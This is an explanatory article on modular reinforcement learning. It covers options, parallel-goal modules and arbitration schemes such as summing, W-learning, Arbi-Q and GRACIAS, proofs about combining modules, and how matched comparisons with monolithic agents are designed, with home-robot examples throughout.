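# Modular reinforcement learning: transfer, adaptation and repair with separate sub-policies

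## What a modular agent is and what is claimed for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards instead of worked examples. The agent tries actions in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A monolithic agent has a single policy network that takes in everything the agent perceives and outputs the next action, so all learning changes the same network. A modular agent has several modules, or sub-policies, that learn separately, and an arbitrator that selects which module acts at a given moment or determines how their outputs combine.

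Advocates of modular agents claim three benefits: transfer, adaptation and targeted repair. Transfer means reusing modules from old tasks on new ones. Adaptation means recovering faster when the environment changes. Targeted repair means that an engineer can correct the module at fault and leave the rest alone. Advocates often argue for all three together, but evidence for one is fairly weak evidence for the others.

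### How an agent learns from reward

Take a home robot that fetches cups, mops up spills and has to get back to its charger before the battery runs out. At each time step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$ (its position, its battery level, what its camera shows), takes an action $a_t$ (turn a wheel, close the gripper) and receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, say +10 for a delivered cup and −1 for a second of battery use. The next state depends on chance, with probabilities fixed by the present state and action alone:

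$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. The robot's aim is to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect after taking it and following the policy from then on:

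$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi \,\right]$$

An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy needs nothing else, since it can take the action with the highest Q-value in every state. In practice it starts with bad estimates and improves them. One common method, Q-learning, compares the estimate before a step with a slightly better-informed estimate after it. The gap is the one-step temporal-difference error:

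$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose the robot values "drive towards the spill" at 5. It drives, receives a reward of −1 for battery use, and reaches a state whose best action has a value of 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $-1 + 7.2 - 5 = 1.2$, and the robot raises its estimate by a small fraction of that error, perhaps to 5.12. It can do this before it knows whether the floor ends up clean.

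Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. If the policy has adjustable weights $\theta$ and $J$ is its expected return, the agent changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\,\big(q_i - c(s_i)\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the discounted reward that followed step $i$ and $c(s_i)$ is a running estimate of what usually follows from that state. Actions that turned out better than usual become more likely. Since $q_i$ includes everything that came afterwards, a cup dropped at the end of a trip counts, after discounting, against every action before it, including the perfectly good ones.

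An on-policy method learns only from experience that the current policy generated, while an off-policy method can also learn from actions that another policy selected. Q-learning is off-policy, so one module of a modular agent can learn from periods when another module was in control.

### Dividing the agent in time

Fetching a cup can be divided into stages: open the kitchen door, grasp the cup, carry it back, and return to the charger. Each stage can have its own module. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave this idea its standard form, the option. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The start set $I$ contains the states where the option can start, the policy $\pi$ selects actions while the option runs, and the stopping rule $\beta$ gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

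Two of their illustrations fit the home robot. A door-opening option has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. It is available only where there is a door, and it ends when the door is open. A docking option is available only where the charger is in sight, and it ends ($\beta = 1$) once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. Because the option can start only near the charger's line of sight, the docking policy never has to cover the rest of the house.

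The arbitrator here is a policy over options. It picks one of the options available in the current state and does not choose again until that option ends. Sutton and colleagues showed that interrupting an option midway can do better than running each one to its end. Not every design keeps all three components. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) drops the start set and lets a sub-policy end by emitting a special stop action. Its arbitrator runs the sub-policies in the order given by a list of subtask names.

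Dividing a task this way can cause problems at the handoff, when one module stops and the next starts from the state it left. Suppose the carrying module learned to reach the living room as fast as possible. It arrives at speed, facing away from the charger, and the docking module spends ten seconds turning round. The reward lost that way is the handoff cost, and if the carrying module's training ended at the living-room door, its reward did not include that loss. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) requires the set of states in which one module may exit to lie wholly inside another module's start set or not overlap it at all. A module that can follow from one exit state can then follow from all of them, but the rule does not prevent the slow turn.

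### Dividing the agent by simultaneous goals

Some of the robot's needs never come one at a time. While it carries the cup, its battery drains, the floor gets dirty and the dog walks across its path. In *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys distinguishes subtasks that finish and follow one another from subtasks that run in parallel, interrupt each other and are typically only partly satisfied.

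When needs are parallel, each module has its own reward and learns its own Q-values. The battery module's reward depends only on charge, and the floor module's only on dirt. The arbitrator is now needed at every time step, because the robot has one pair of wheels and every module has a value for each way of turning them. A simple arbitrator adds the values and takes the action with the highest total, $\arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes an agent of this type that must keep four internal levels near a set point. It has four Q-networks that receive the same input, and each network's reward is computed from only one level. Its monolithic counterpart is a single Q-network with a reward computed from all four.

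The choice of arbitrator changes what the robot does. Suppose that at a junction the battery module's values for left, straight on and right are 10, 7 and 4, and the floor module's are 3, 8 and 9. The totals are 13, 15 and 13, so a summing arbitrator sends the robot straight on, although neither module gives that action its highest value. An arbitrator that gives control to whichever module has the single highest value sends it left. W-learning and other schemes also pick one winner per step, and the choice of winner can itself be learned. As Humphrys describes it, the scheme in Lin's *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993) has a controlling agent that learns $Q(x,i)$, the value of putting module $i$ in charge in state $x$.

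### Dividing the network into parts

A manufacturer may sell the home robot in two bodies, one on wheels and one on legs, and want three jobs from each. It could train six monolithic policies, one for each combination, or split each robot's network into two parts. A job part turns the camera image into a description of what should happen to the cup, and a body part turns that description into motor commands. Three job parts and two body parts cover all six combinations, and the manufacturer can try pairing parts that were never trained together. In 2016, Devin and colleagues built modular networks for transfer between tasks and robots.

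Both parts run at every time step, one feeding its output to the other, so no arbitrator has to choose between them as the robot moves. The arbitrator's role is reduced to deciding which job part to connect to which body part, and a person does that beforehand.

Real agents mix these divisions, and some have modules with no assigned job. Ring and Schaul, in *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, classify modules by what limits them: their goal, the part of the observation they receive, the region of states they cover, or their capacity. They built an agent from capacity-limited modules, using linear functions too simple to solve the task alone. Each module outputs Q-values $q$ and a prediction $p$ of its own error, and the arbitrator ranks modules by $q - |p|$. Two modules quickly solved a four-state problem that no single linear module can solve. In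 a second task, where the agent moved a small window over a random bitmap, reward rose with the number of modules. However, the positions where each module won were scattered, and neighbouring positions often belonged to different modules, so learning that "module 3" is at fault would tell an engineer very little about what to repair.

Some agents are only partly modular. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) studies tasks that pass through known phases and places three designs on a scale from shared to separate: a single network that receives the phase as an input, a "multi-head" network with shared early layers and a separate output layer per phase, and a fully separate network per phase.

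### Where the idea came from

Around 1990, robot builders were combining task modules with a way of switching between them, but their robots did not learn both. Rodney Brooks wired fixed switching circuitry between task modules. Pattie Maes and Brooks had a robot learn the switching between hand-built modules, while Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell had one learn the modules and kept the switching fixed. Singh (1992), in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, trained a system that learned both. He took a gating network that Robert Jacobs and others had built for supervised learning and replaced its expert modules with Q-learning modules. At each step the module whose output is closest to the target receives the largest correction, so the modules gradually specialise, and the gate learns which one to use for each task. Lin trained a simulated mobile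 robot on elementary skills and then on a coordinating skill that used them as if they were single actions. The robot could not learn the same task in a reasonable time without dividing it into skills. He also calculated that, in a discrete and deterministic world with $n$ states, several levels of hierarchy reduce the number of practice actions from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $n \log n$. The calculation assumes a reset that places the robot near each subgoal during training, and human designers supplied the hierarchy.

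General frameworks followed. Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell's hierarchical abstract machines (1998) let a programmer write part of a policy as an automaton and have the agent learn the rest. Options came in 1999, and Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ (2000) split the value function along a hierarchy of subtasks. In the 2010s modules became deep neural networks, which could take raw, high-dimensional input, as in the modular policy networks and policy sketches of 2016 and 2017. Modular designs are still in use. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), a general-purpose robot model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, hands control to small specialist policies for particular skills. Each specialist serves every task assigned to its skill but does not carry over to a different general-purpose model, which needs its own specialists.

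### What any comparison has to control

A monolithic agent can in principle do whatever a modular one can. Loussouarn and colleagues prove this for tasks with known phases. Given separate policies $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{M-1}$, they define one policy that receives the phase $m$ as an input and acts as $\pi_m$ would. With unlimited networks and data, the two agents reach the same best return. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), adds that a fixed set of options can exclude the best policy, which single-step actions can always express. Any advantage of modules must therefore come from learning with finite networks and finite experience. Careless comparisons don't match the agents on network size and experience.

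If five equally used modules share a budget of ten million training steps, each learns from about two million, while the monolithic agent learns from all ten million. But if each module is as large as the monolithic network, the modular agent has five times as many weights and may perform better only because it is larger. A matched comparison gives both agents the same training budget and total network size. It also repeats every run from several random starting points (seeds), because two runs of the same algorithm can differ a good deal.

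### The transfer claim

A robot that can open the kitchen door should not have to learn to open doors again in order to fetch the post. But reusing a fixed skill has limits. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a ready-made door skill spares the agent the motor details, but it may fail if the door sticks and needs a push and a jiggle, where a more flexible policy would have succeeded. Finding good skills also takes experience, so it saves experience overall only if the agent uses those skills in a series of later tasks.

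To show an advantage in transfer, a modular agent has to do better on held-out tasks than a monolithic agent trained on the same earlier tasks. A monolithic agent trained from scratch is too weak a baseline, because almost any agent with relevant practice would beat it. Zero-shot performance, with no further training, should be scored separately from the speed of later learning. Andreas and colleagues do this with two tests, one in which the agent receives the list of subtasks for an unseen task and another in which it has to work out the sequence by trial and error. The list is a strong hint, so the monolithic agent should get it too, and Andreas and colleagues did compare against a policy conditioned directly on the list.

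Singh's simulations compared a modular agent with a set of separate learners, one for each task. A robot moved on an 8 × 8 grid with three elementary tasks (go to A, to B, to C) and three composite ones, such as going to A and then C. With only the elementary tasks, the separate learners were faster because the modular agent's gate took time to learn. With all six tasks, the modular agent started worse but then learned the whole set rapidly, while the separate learners took far longer on the composite tasks. This is good evidence that sharing between tasks is better than learning each one separately. But every learner used lookup tables, and the separate learners could not reuse anything between tasks, so the result doesn't show how the modular agent would compare with a single network that shares its weights across all six.

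### The adaptation claim

If a household robot's owner lays carpet over the kitchen tiles, its mopping module needs to change but its grasping module still works. An agent that can change the first without affecting the second should recover quickly. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, give a similar example of a burrito kitchen where the meat makes customers ill. The cook who adds the meat should do something else, while the one who heats the tortillas should carry on. They define modularity as the capacity of a system's parts to change independently, which is different from reusability. A door-opening module may be reusable and still share a training signal with every other module, so that correcting one also changes the others. They noted that it was still untested whether earlier modular designs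 allowed independent change.

Singh ran into a small version of the problem when he trained one module to reach C, added a second, and set the agent the composite task "B, then C". When he froze the first module, the second learned to reach B without ever practising it as a separate task. When he left the first module free to learn, it partly unlearned its skill before the gate had learned the sequence, and learning took longer overall.

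To test adaptation, an experimenter should start with modular and monolithic agents that perform equally well, expose both to the same change, and measure how much experience each needs to recover and how well it still does everything that did not change. The choice of change affects the result. Carpet affects only one module, but a worn wheel motor affects carrying, mopping and docking, so three modules must each learn the same adjustment from a share of the data, while a monolithic agent can learn it once. Testing only changes like carpet therefore largely decides the comparison in the modular agent's favor.

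### The repair claim

The argument for repair comes from ordinary engineering, where a team specifies each component, tests it alone, and replaces it if it fails. Neary and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning. Each module gets entry conditions, exit conditions, a time limit and a minimum success probability $p_c$, which it must reach from every entry state. In their example, an agent has to cross a labyrinth with a probability of at least 0.95, using one module per room. If the route passes through three rooms and each module succeeds with probability 0.98, the guarantee for the whole route is $0.98^3 \approx 0.94$, just below the target. The engineer can see how much improvement is needed and may achieve it by retraining a single module to about 0.99. The minimum has to hold from every entry state because a retrained module may leave the agent in different places than before.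 If the next module's specification held only on average over the old places, it would no longer guarantee that module's success.

A repair experiment therefore starts from a fault, retrains or replaces one module, and measures whether the failure is gone and whether every task that worked before still works, including those in which the repaired module hands over to a neighbour. The natural baseline is a monolithic agent given the same amount of extra training on the same failure. If the experimenter planted the fault, the experiment skips blame assignment, the work of finding which module caused the failure, which an engineer in the field has to do. When a robot misses its charger, the docking module may be bad, or the carrying module may have left the robot facing the wall, and retraining either one might make the failure disappear. The experience and labour spent on telling the two apart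 should count as part of the repair.

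## Proofs about combining separately learned modules

A robot can behave badly even when its battery module and its floor module each do their own job very well. For some ways of combining modules, researchers have proved that this cannot happen, or that the loss stays below a known amount. All of these proofs have conditions, and most require the modules to have shared an environment, a unit of reward, or the robot's overall policy while they learned. Like the proof that one shared policy can represent any set of specialists, these proofs compare finished agents, so none of them shows that a modular agent learns faster.

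### Adding the modules' Q-values

Suppose the robot's overall reward is the sum of its modules' rewards, $r = \sum_i r_i$, and fix some policy $\pi$ for the whole robot. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the modules' Q-values add up exactly:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

A summing arbitrator therefore gets the right totals as long as every module's Q-values describe the policy the robot actually follows. The homeostatic agent with four internal levels also uses a summing arbitrator.

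Q-learning breaks that condition. When module $i$ updates its estimate, the term $\max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$ assumes that module $i$ will pick the next action, and the one after that, although the arbitrator may pick something else. Module $i$ ends up with $Q_i^*$, the values it would have with the robot to itself. No shared policy can earn a module more than that. If $Q^*$ stands for the best achievable values of the summed reward, then

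$$\sum_i Q_i^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a)$$

and the total can be too high wherever the modules' best actions conflict further along.

The error can leave a robot stuck. For example, a robot might be in a doorway with the charger one step to the left and a spill one step to the right. Reaching the charger gives the battery module a reward of 1, reaching the spill gives the floor module a reward of 1, and either one ends the task. The robot can also wait. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the battery module learns a value of 1 for left and 0 for right. It learns 0.9 for waiting, because if it alone controlled the robot, the robot would go left at the next step. The floor module likewise learns 0 for left, 1 for right and 0.9 for waiting. The totals are 1 for left, 1 for right and 1.8 for waiting, so the robot waits. The totals are the same at every step, so it waits forever and never receives a reward. Gupta, Anand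 and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call each module's assumption of sole control an "illusion of control".

The cure is to train the modules on-policy. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the robot really takes next:

$$\delta_{i,t} = r_{i,t+1} + \gamma\, Q_i(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q_i(s_t, a_t)$$

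If the doorway robot starts from the same values and waits, its next action is also to wait, so each module's value for waiting drops from 0.9 towards 0.81, then towards 0.73, and so on. With full-size updates, the total falls below 1 after six updates, and the robot moves. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proved the general result that if every module runs Sarsa and the arbitrator maximises the sum, the robot reaches the policy that is best for the summed reward, whereas modules running Q-learning lead to a worse one. Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, developed an equivalent method called GM-Sarsa. They objected to earlier methods that found the best policy for each goal and then merged them, since policies optimised separately may perform badly once merged.

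Splitting a task into modules can greatly reduce the number of states each learner must handle. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a simulated bunny that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. A monolithic learner must handle $25^3 = 15{,}625$ combinations of bunny, food and wolf positions, while a food module and a wolf module must handle 625 each.

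But modules trained with Sarsa are not really learned separately. The battery module's Q-values are for a robot with a particular floor module and arbitrator, and they are wrong for any other robot until the module has had more training there. A Q-learning module's values estimate the return if that module alone controlled the robot. They depend only on the environment and the module's own reward, so they stay correct whichever modules it is combined with. An engineer who wants a library of ready-made modules can therefore reuse Q-learning modules without retraining, but an arbitrator that adds up their values will overestimate the return.

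### Reusing old policies under a new reward

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, took a different case, where the environment stays fixed and only the reward changes. The robot already has policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ from old tasks. Let $Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ be the value, under the new reward, of taking action $a$ and then following old policy $i$. The rule they propose, generalised policy improvement, takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies:

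$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every old one, from every state, before any training on the new task. If the robot has only estimates of the Q-values, each off by at most $\epsilon$, the new policy may fall short of the best old one, but only by a limited amount:

$$\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

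The possible loss is 20 times the estimation error when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 200 times when $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is loose for tasks with long horizons unless the estimates are very good.

The proof is short. Write $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ for $\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$. Imagine that the robot takes action $a$, then one action from the new policy $\pi$, and collects $Q_{\max}$ from there. Since $\pi$ picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, for every old policy $i$

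$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\big] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

One step of the new policy therefore never lowers the value below $Q_{\max}$. Repeating the argument for each further step pushes the remaining $Q_{\max}$ term further into the discounted future, until only the true value of $\pi$ remains, and that value is at least $Q_{\max}$. With estimates in place of true values, each step can lose up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. The discounted sum of those losses is $(1+\gamma)\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and comparing the estimates with the true values at the end adds one more $\epsilon$, for a total of $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

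Evaluating every old policy on every new task would normally take a lot of experience. Successor features avoid that. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, $r = \phi \cdot w$, where $\phi$ might count cups delivered and spills cleaned, and $w$ contains the price of each. The robot learns, for each policy, the discounted amount of every feature to expect, $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$. Then

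$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

and a new task means a new $w$ and a multiplication. Say the robot is at a junction with a cup policy and a spill policy, and the new task pays 1 per cup and 2 per spill:

| First action, then policy | Cups expected | Spills expected | Value on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, cup policy | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Right, cup policy | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
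| Left, spill policy | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Right, spill policy | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The robot turns right. It repeats the comparison at the next step, so it can switch between the two policies and may do better than either.

Generalised policy improvement resembles the arbitrator that gives control to whichever module has the highest value, but that arbitrator has no such guarantee. Generalised policy improvement scores every old policy on the new reward, so a 6.5 and a 4.5 are comparable. The arbitrator compares values in different units, such as a battery module's 10 and a floor module's 9, which come from unrelated reward functions.

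The guarantee compares the combined policy only with the old policies, not with the best policy for the new task, so if every old policy does very badly on the new task, the combined one may too. Liu and Ahmad (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition*, explain that rules that combine values across subtasks assume the robot can accomplish all of them at once and overestimate when it cannot, while generalised policy improvement assumes one at a time and underestimates. They also point out that searching over all actions is impossible with continuous motor commands, so their version considers only actions sampled from the old policies.

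The environment's dynamics also have to stay the same. Barreto and colleagues note that separating $\psi$ from $w$ should mean relearning only one of them when something changes. This works well when prices change. But laying carpet over the kitchen tiles changes how the robot moves, so the successor features of every old policy that crosses the kitchen go out of date.

### Exact AND and OR

For one narrow class of tasks, separately learned modules can be combined perfectly. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) study tasks that end when the agent reaches one of several goals. They ask when an agent that has learned tasks $A$ and $B$ can do "A and B", "A or B" and "not A" with no further learning.

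Ordinary Q-values don't contain enough information to find a place that satisfies two separately learned tasks. Suppose the home robot has to park somewhere. It loses 0.1 reward per step and gets 2 for parking in a suitable place and 0 for parking in an unsuitable one. In the first task, a suitable place has a socket, as the study (2 steps away) and the kitchen (13 steps away) do. In the second, it has a tiled floor, as the hall (3 steps away) and the kitchen do. The robot's Q-values reflect the trip to the study in the first task and the trip to the hall in the second. Neither set of values reflects the trip to the kitchen, the only place that satisfies both tasks.

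So Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent learn an extended Q-value $\bar Q(s,g,a)$, with a separate entry for every goal $g$. While the agent learns the entry for the kitchen, stopping anywhere else brings a very large penalty, so the entry really does describe a trip to the kitchen. Combining tasks then takes one arithmetic operation per entry:

$$\bar Q_{A \wedge B} = \min(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B), \qquad \bar Q_{A \vee B} = \max(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B), \qquad \bar Q_{\neg A} = \bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}} - \bar Q_A$$

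Here "all" is the task in which every goal is suitable and "none" the task in which no goal is. For the parking robot, the values of the best route to each place are:

| Parking place | Socket | Tiles | Both (min) | Either (max) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, 2 steps | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Hall, 3 steps | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Kitchen, 13 steps | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

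The robot goes to the place with the highest entry in the relevant column, which is the kitchen for "both" and the study for "either". The last column shows the average, which earlier work used to approximate AND. The average sends the robot to the study, which has no tiles, because it still gives half the reward for meeting one of the two requirements.

The minimum is exact because every entry in the table is a travel penalty plus a final reward, and the travel penalty $c$ to a given place is the same in both tasks. Since $\min(c+x,\, c+y) = c + \min(x,y)$, the minimum of the two values is the value for a task whose final reward is the minimum of the two final rewards, which is how Nangue Tasse and colleagues define AND. The same argument works for OR and NOT.

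The cancellation also explains the restrictions. All tasks must share the same states, actions and transitions, the transitions must be deterministic, and the rewards may differ only at the goals. With random transitions, the best route to a place could depend on how much the place is worth, and the travel costs would no longer cancel. The theorem also doesn't cover a floor module that earns reward for dirt picked up along the way, or tasks with ordered steps, such as "fetch the cup, then dock", which options handle. The researchers report that the combined policies were still identical or very close to optimal in extra experiments with random transitions, with rewards along the way and with differing end states, but they have no proof for those cases.

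When these conditions hold, a few modules can cover many tasks. In a grid world with four rooms, two base tasks are enough to distinguish every room if one separates top from bottom and the other separates left from right. Boolean expressions over the two can then describe any of the $2^4 = 16$ possible sets of acceptable rooms. With $n$ base tasks, there can be up to $2^{2^n}$ such sets.

### When the modules' rewards have different scales

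Nangue Tasse and colleagues could take a minimum across modules because both modules used the same reward for the same thing. Modules from different designers will not. Suppose module 1's Q-values are 1.0 for left and 0.2 for right, and module 2's are 0.5 and 0.9. An arbitrator that sums them gets 1.5 for left and 1.1 for right, so the robot goes left. If module 2's designer then multiplies all its rewards by ten, its Q-values become 5 and 9, the totals become 6.0 and 9.2, and the robot goes right. The robot's choice changes even though module 1 is the same and the ratio between module 2's Q-values is too.

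This is consistent with Russell and Zimdars's proof that the robot maximises the sum of the rewards, because multiplying one reward by ten changes the sum. But nobody meant to change the robot's priorities. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) gives an example in which food is two squares to the bunny's right, with the wolf in between. When the modules' rewards are on matched scales, the bunny moves away. When the food module's rewards are multiplied by ten, moving right scores higher, 7.6 to 7.15, and the wolf eats the bunny.

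One response is to stop adding values and look at what each module stands to lose. Humphrys, in *W-learning*, gives every module $i$ a number $W_i(x)$ for every state $x$, and the module with the highest number picks the action. When module $i$ loses the contest, it compares what it expected from its own choice $a_i$ with what it got:

$$W_i(x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(x) + \alpha\Big(Q_i(x,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\big)\Big)$$

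where $y$ is the next state and $\alpha$ a learning rate. In the example with values 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, module 1 loses 0.8 when the robot goes right and module 2 loses 0.4 when it goes left. The two may swap the lead a few times while their W-values are small. But once module 1's passes 0.4, module 2 can never overtake it, and the robot settles on left. Humphrys sketches a proof that the competition always settles, since the lead can change only while W-values keep rising. The winner's own number stays frozen, because it loses nothing while it is in charge. If it kept updating, it would sink to zero and the contest would never end.

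Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, sums up the principle as "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness" and contrasts it with "Maximize the Best Happiness", where the highest Q-value wins, and "Maximize Collective Happiness", which adds the values up. All three compare numbers across modules, so the tenfold increase changes W-learning's choice too. Module 2 now loses 4.0 when the robot goes left, so the robot goes right. Humphrys's own results show the same effect. A simulated robot with a food, a nest and a predator module gathered 7.22 pieces of food per 100 steps and met a predator 0.05 times when the modules' rewards were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. With the predator reward at 0.9, it met none and gathered 0.34 pieces. Humphrys treats this as a convenience, because a designer or a genetic algorithm can adjust the rewards, and it is one when a single designer builds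 all the modules. When the modules come from different designers, somebody has to search for the right settings again for every new team.

### The limit on any arbitrator

Could a cleverer formula solve the problem? Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that none can. They treat the modules as voters and the action as the outcome of an election, and apply Arrow's theorem from social choice theory. As Simpkins and Isbell set out the argument, a good arbitrator should have five properties:

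- Universality: it works for any possible set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers action A, the robot does A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how it ranks left against right depends only on how the modules rank those two, whatever they think of reversing.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one module's Q-values does not affect the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no single module always gets its way.

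With three or more actions, no arbitrator has all five.

With two actions and an odd number of modules, a majority vote meets every condition. With three actions, it fails universality because some sets of rankings produce no winner. Suppose the battery module ranks left, straight, right; the floor module ranks straight, right, left; and the cup module ranks right, left, straight. Two of the three then prefer left to straight, two prefer straight to right, and two prefer right to left.

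Rescaling every module to the same range, with its best action at 1 and its worst at 0, gives scale invariance but violates independence. For example, the two modules above could have a third action, reversing. If reversing has a value of −3 in module 1 and 0.5 in module 2, the rescaled totals are 1.0 for left and 1.8 for right. If those values are instead 0.2 and −3.1, the totals are 1.9 for left and 1.0 for right. The choice switches from right to left, although the robot reverses in neither case and both modules' original values for left and right are unchanged.

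Multiplying the modules' values makes the robot's choice independent of each module's unit, but not of its zero point, which is just as arbitrary. For the two modules above, the products are 0.5 and 0.18 before the tenfold change and 5.0 and 1.8 after it, so the choice stays the same. Subtracting 0.45 from both of module 2's original values leaves that module's preferences unchanged, but the products become 0.05 and 0.09, so the robot now turns right. Arrow's theorem needs scale invariance that covers shifts as well as multiplication. That seems the right requirement for separately written modules, whose authors will disagree about both units and zero points.

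### Arbitrators that learn

Bhat and colleagues suggested giving up the last condition and putting a "benevolent dictator" in charge, but left open how it would decide. Simpkins and Isbell supplied an algorithm, Arbi-Q, in which the arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner. In each state it picks module 1 or module 2, and the robot takes the action that module ranks first. A person writes the arbitrator's reward function, which need not be related to the modules' rewards. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten doesn't change its first-ranked action, so it doesn't affect the arbitrator.

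They tested this on the bunny grid. The food module received 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step, and the wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. The arbitrator received 1 for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. GM-Sarsa and Arbi-Q reached similar scores when the modules' rewards were on comparable scales. When the wolf module's rewards were increased tenfold, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score but Arbi-Q did not. Arbi-Q also learned equally well whether its modules ran Sarsa or Q-learning. This fits the theory, because Arbi-Q never adds the modules' values and so has no totals to overestimate.

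The experiment is a fair demonstration of scale invariance, but it gave Arbi-Q one advantage. The methods were compared on the arbitrator's own reward function, which Arbi-Q was trained on and GM-Sarsa was not. The saving in table size is also modest. If the arbitrator's reward depends on the full state, as it does here, its table needs $15{,}625 \times 2$ entries, half the $15{,}625 \times 4$ of a monolithic learner, and the modules need their own tables as well. Simpkins and Isbell also acknowledge that Arbi-Q always takes its action from one module, so it cannot choose a compromise that no module ranks first, even when that action is best.

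GRACIAS, the method of Gupta and colleagues, allows compromises between modules. Its arbitrator gives every module a weight $w_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 in each state, and the robot takes the action with the highest weighted total, $\sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$. Giving one module a weight of 1 and the rest 0 reproduces Arbi-Q, and equal weights reproduce plain summing. The arbitrator learns the weights from an overall reward while the modules are also learning, so each must adapt to changes in the other. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for modules with lookup tables and under standard technical assumptions, the process still converges if the arbitrator's learning rate shrinks faster than the modules' do. The modules have then almost finished learning for the current weights each time the arbitrator updates, and the weights barely change while the modules learn. This result is weaker than the one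 for summed Sarsa values because the process may converge only to a local optimum.

Gupta and colleagues compared GRACIAS with summed Q-learning, Arbi-Q and a monolithic deep Q-network on a bunny world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, with five seeds each. When the modules' reward scales didn't match, GRACIAS learned fastest. The monolithic agent was slower but eventually performed about as well, while summing settled on poor policies and Arbi-Q was slow and also fell short. When the scales matched, summing was slightly faster than GRACIAS at first because it has no weights to learn, but it never found a good policy on Qbert. They attribute this to summing giving each module a fixed importance, when a module that matters in one part of the game may be irrelevant in another. GRACIAS learned faster with one module already trained than from scratch.

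Two details weaken the case a little. The mismatched test deliberately used reward settings on which summing was known to do badly, although a separate test over five settings in the bunny world supports the same conclusion. On Qbert, each module had its own full-size game-playing network, so the modular agent was probably several times larger than the monolithic one, which may explain part of its faster learning.

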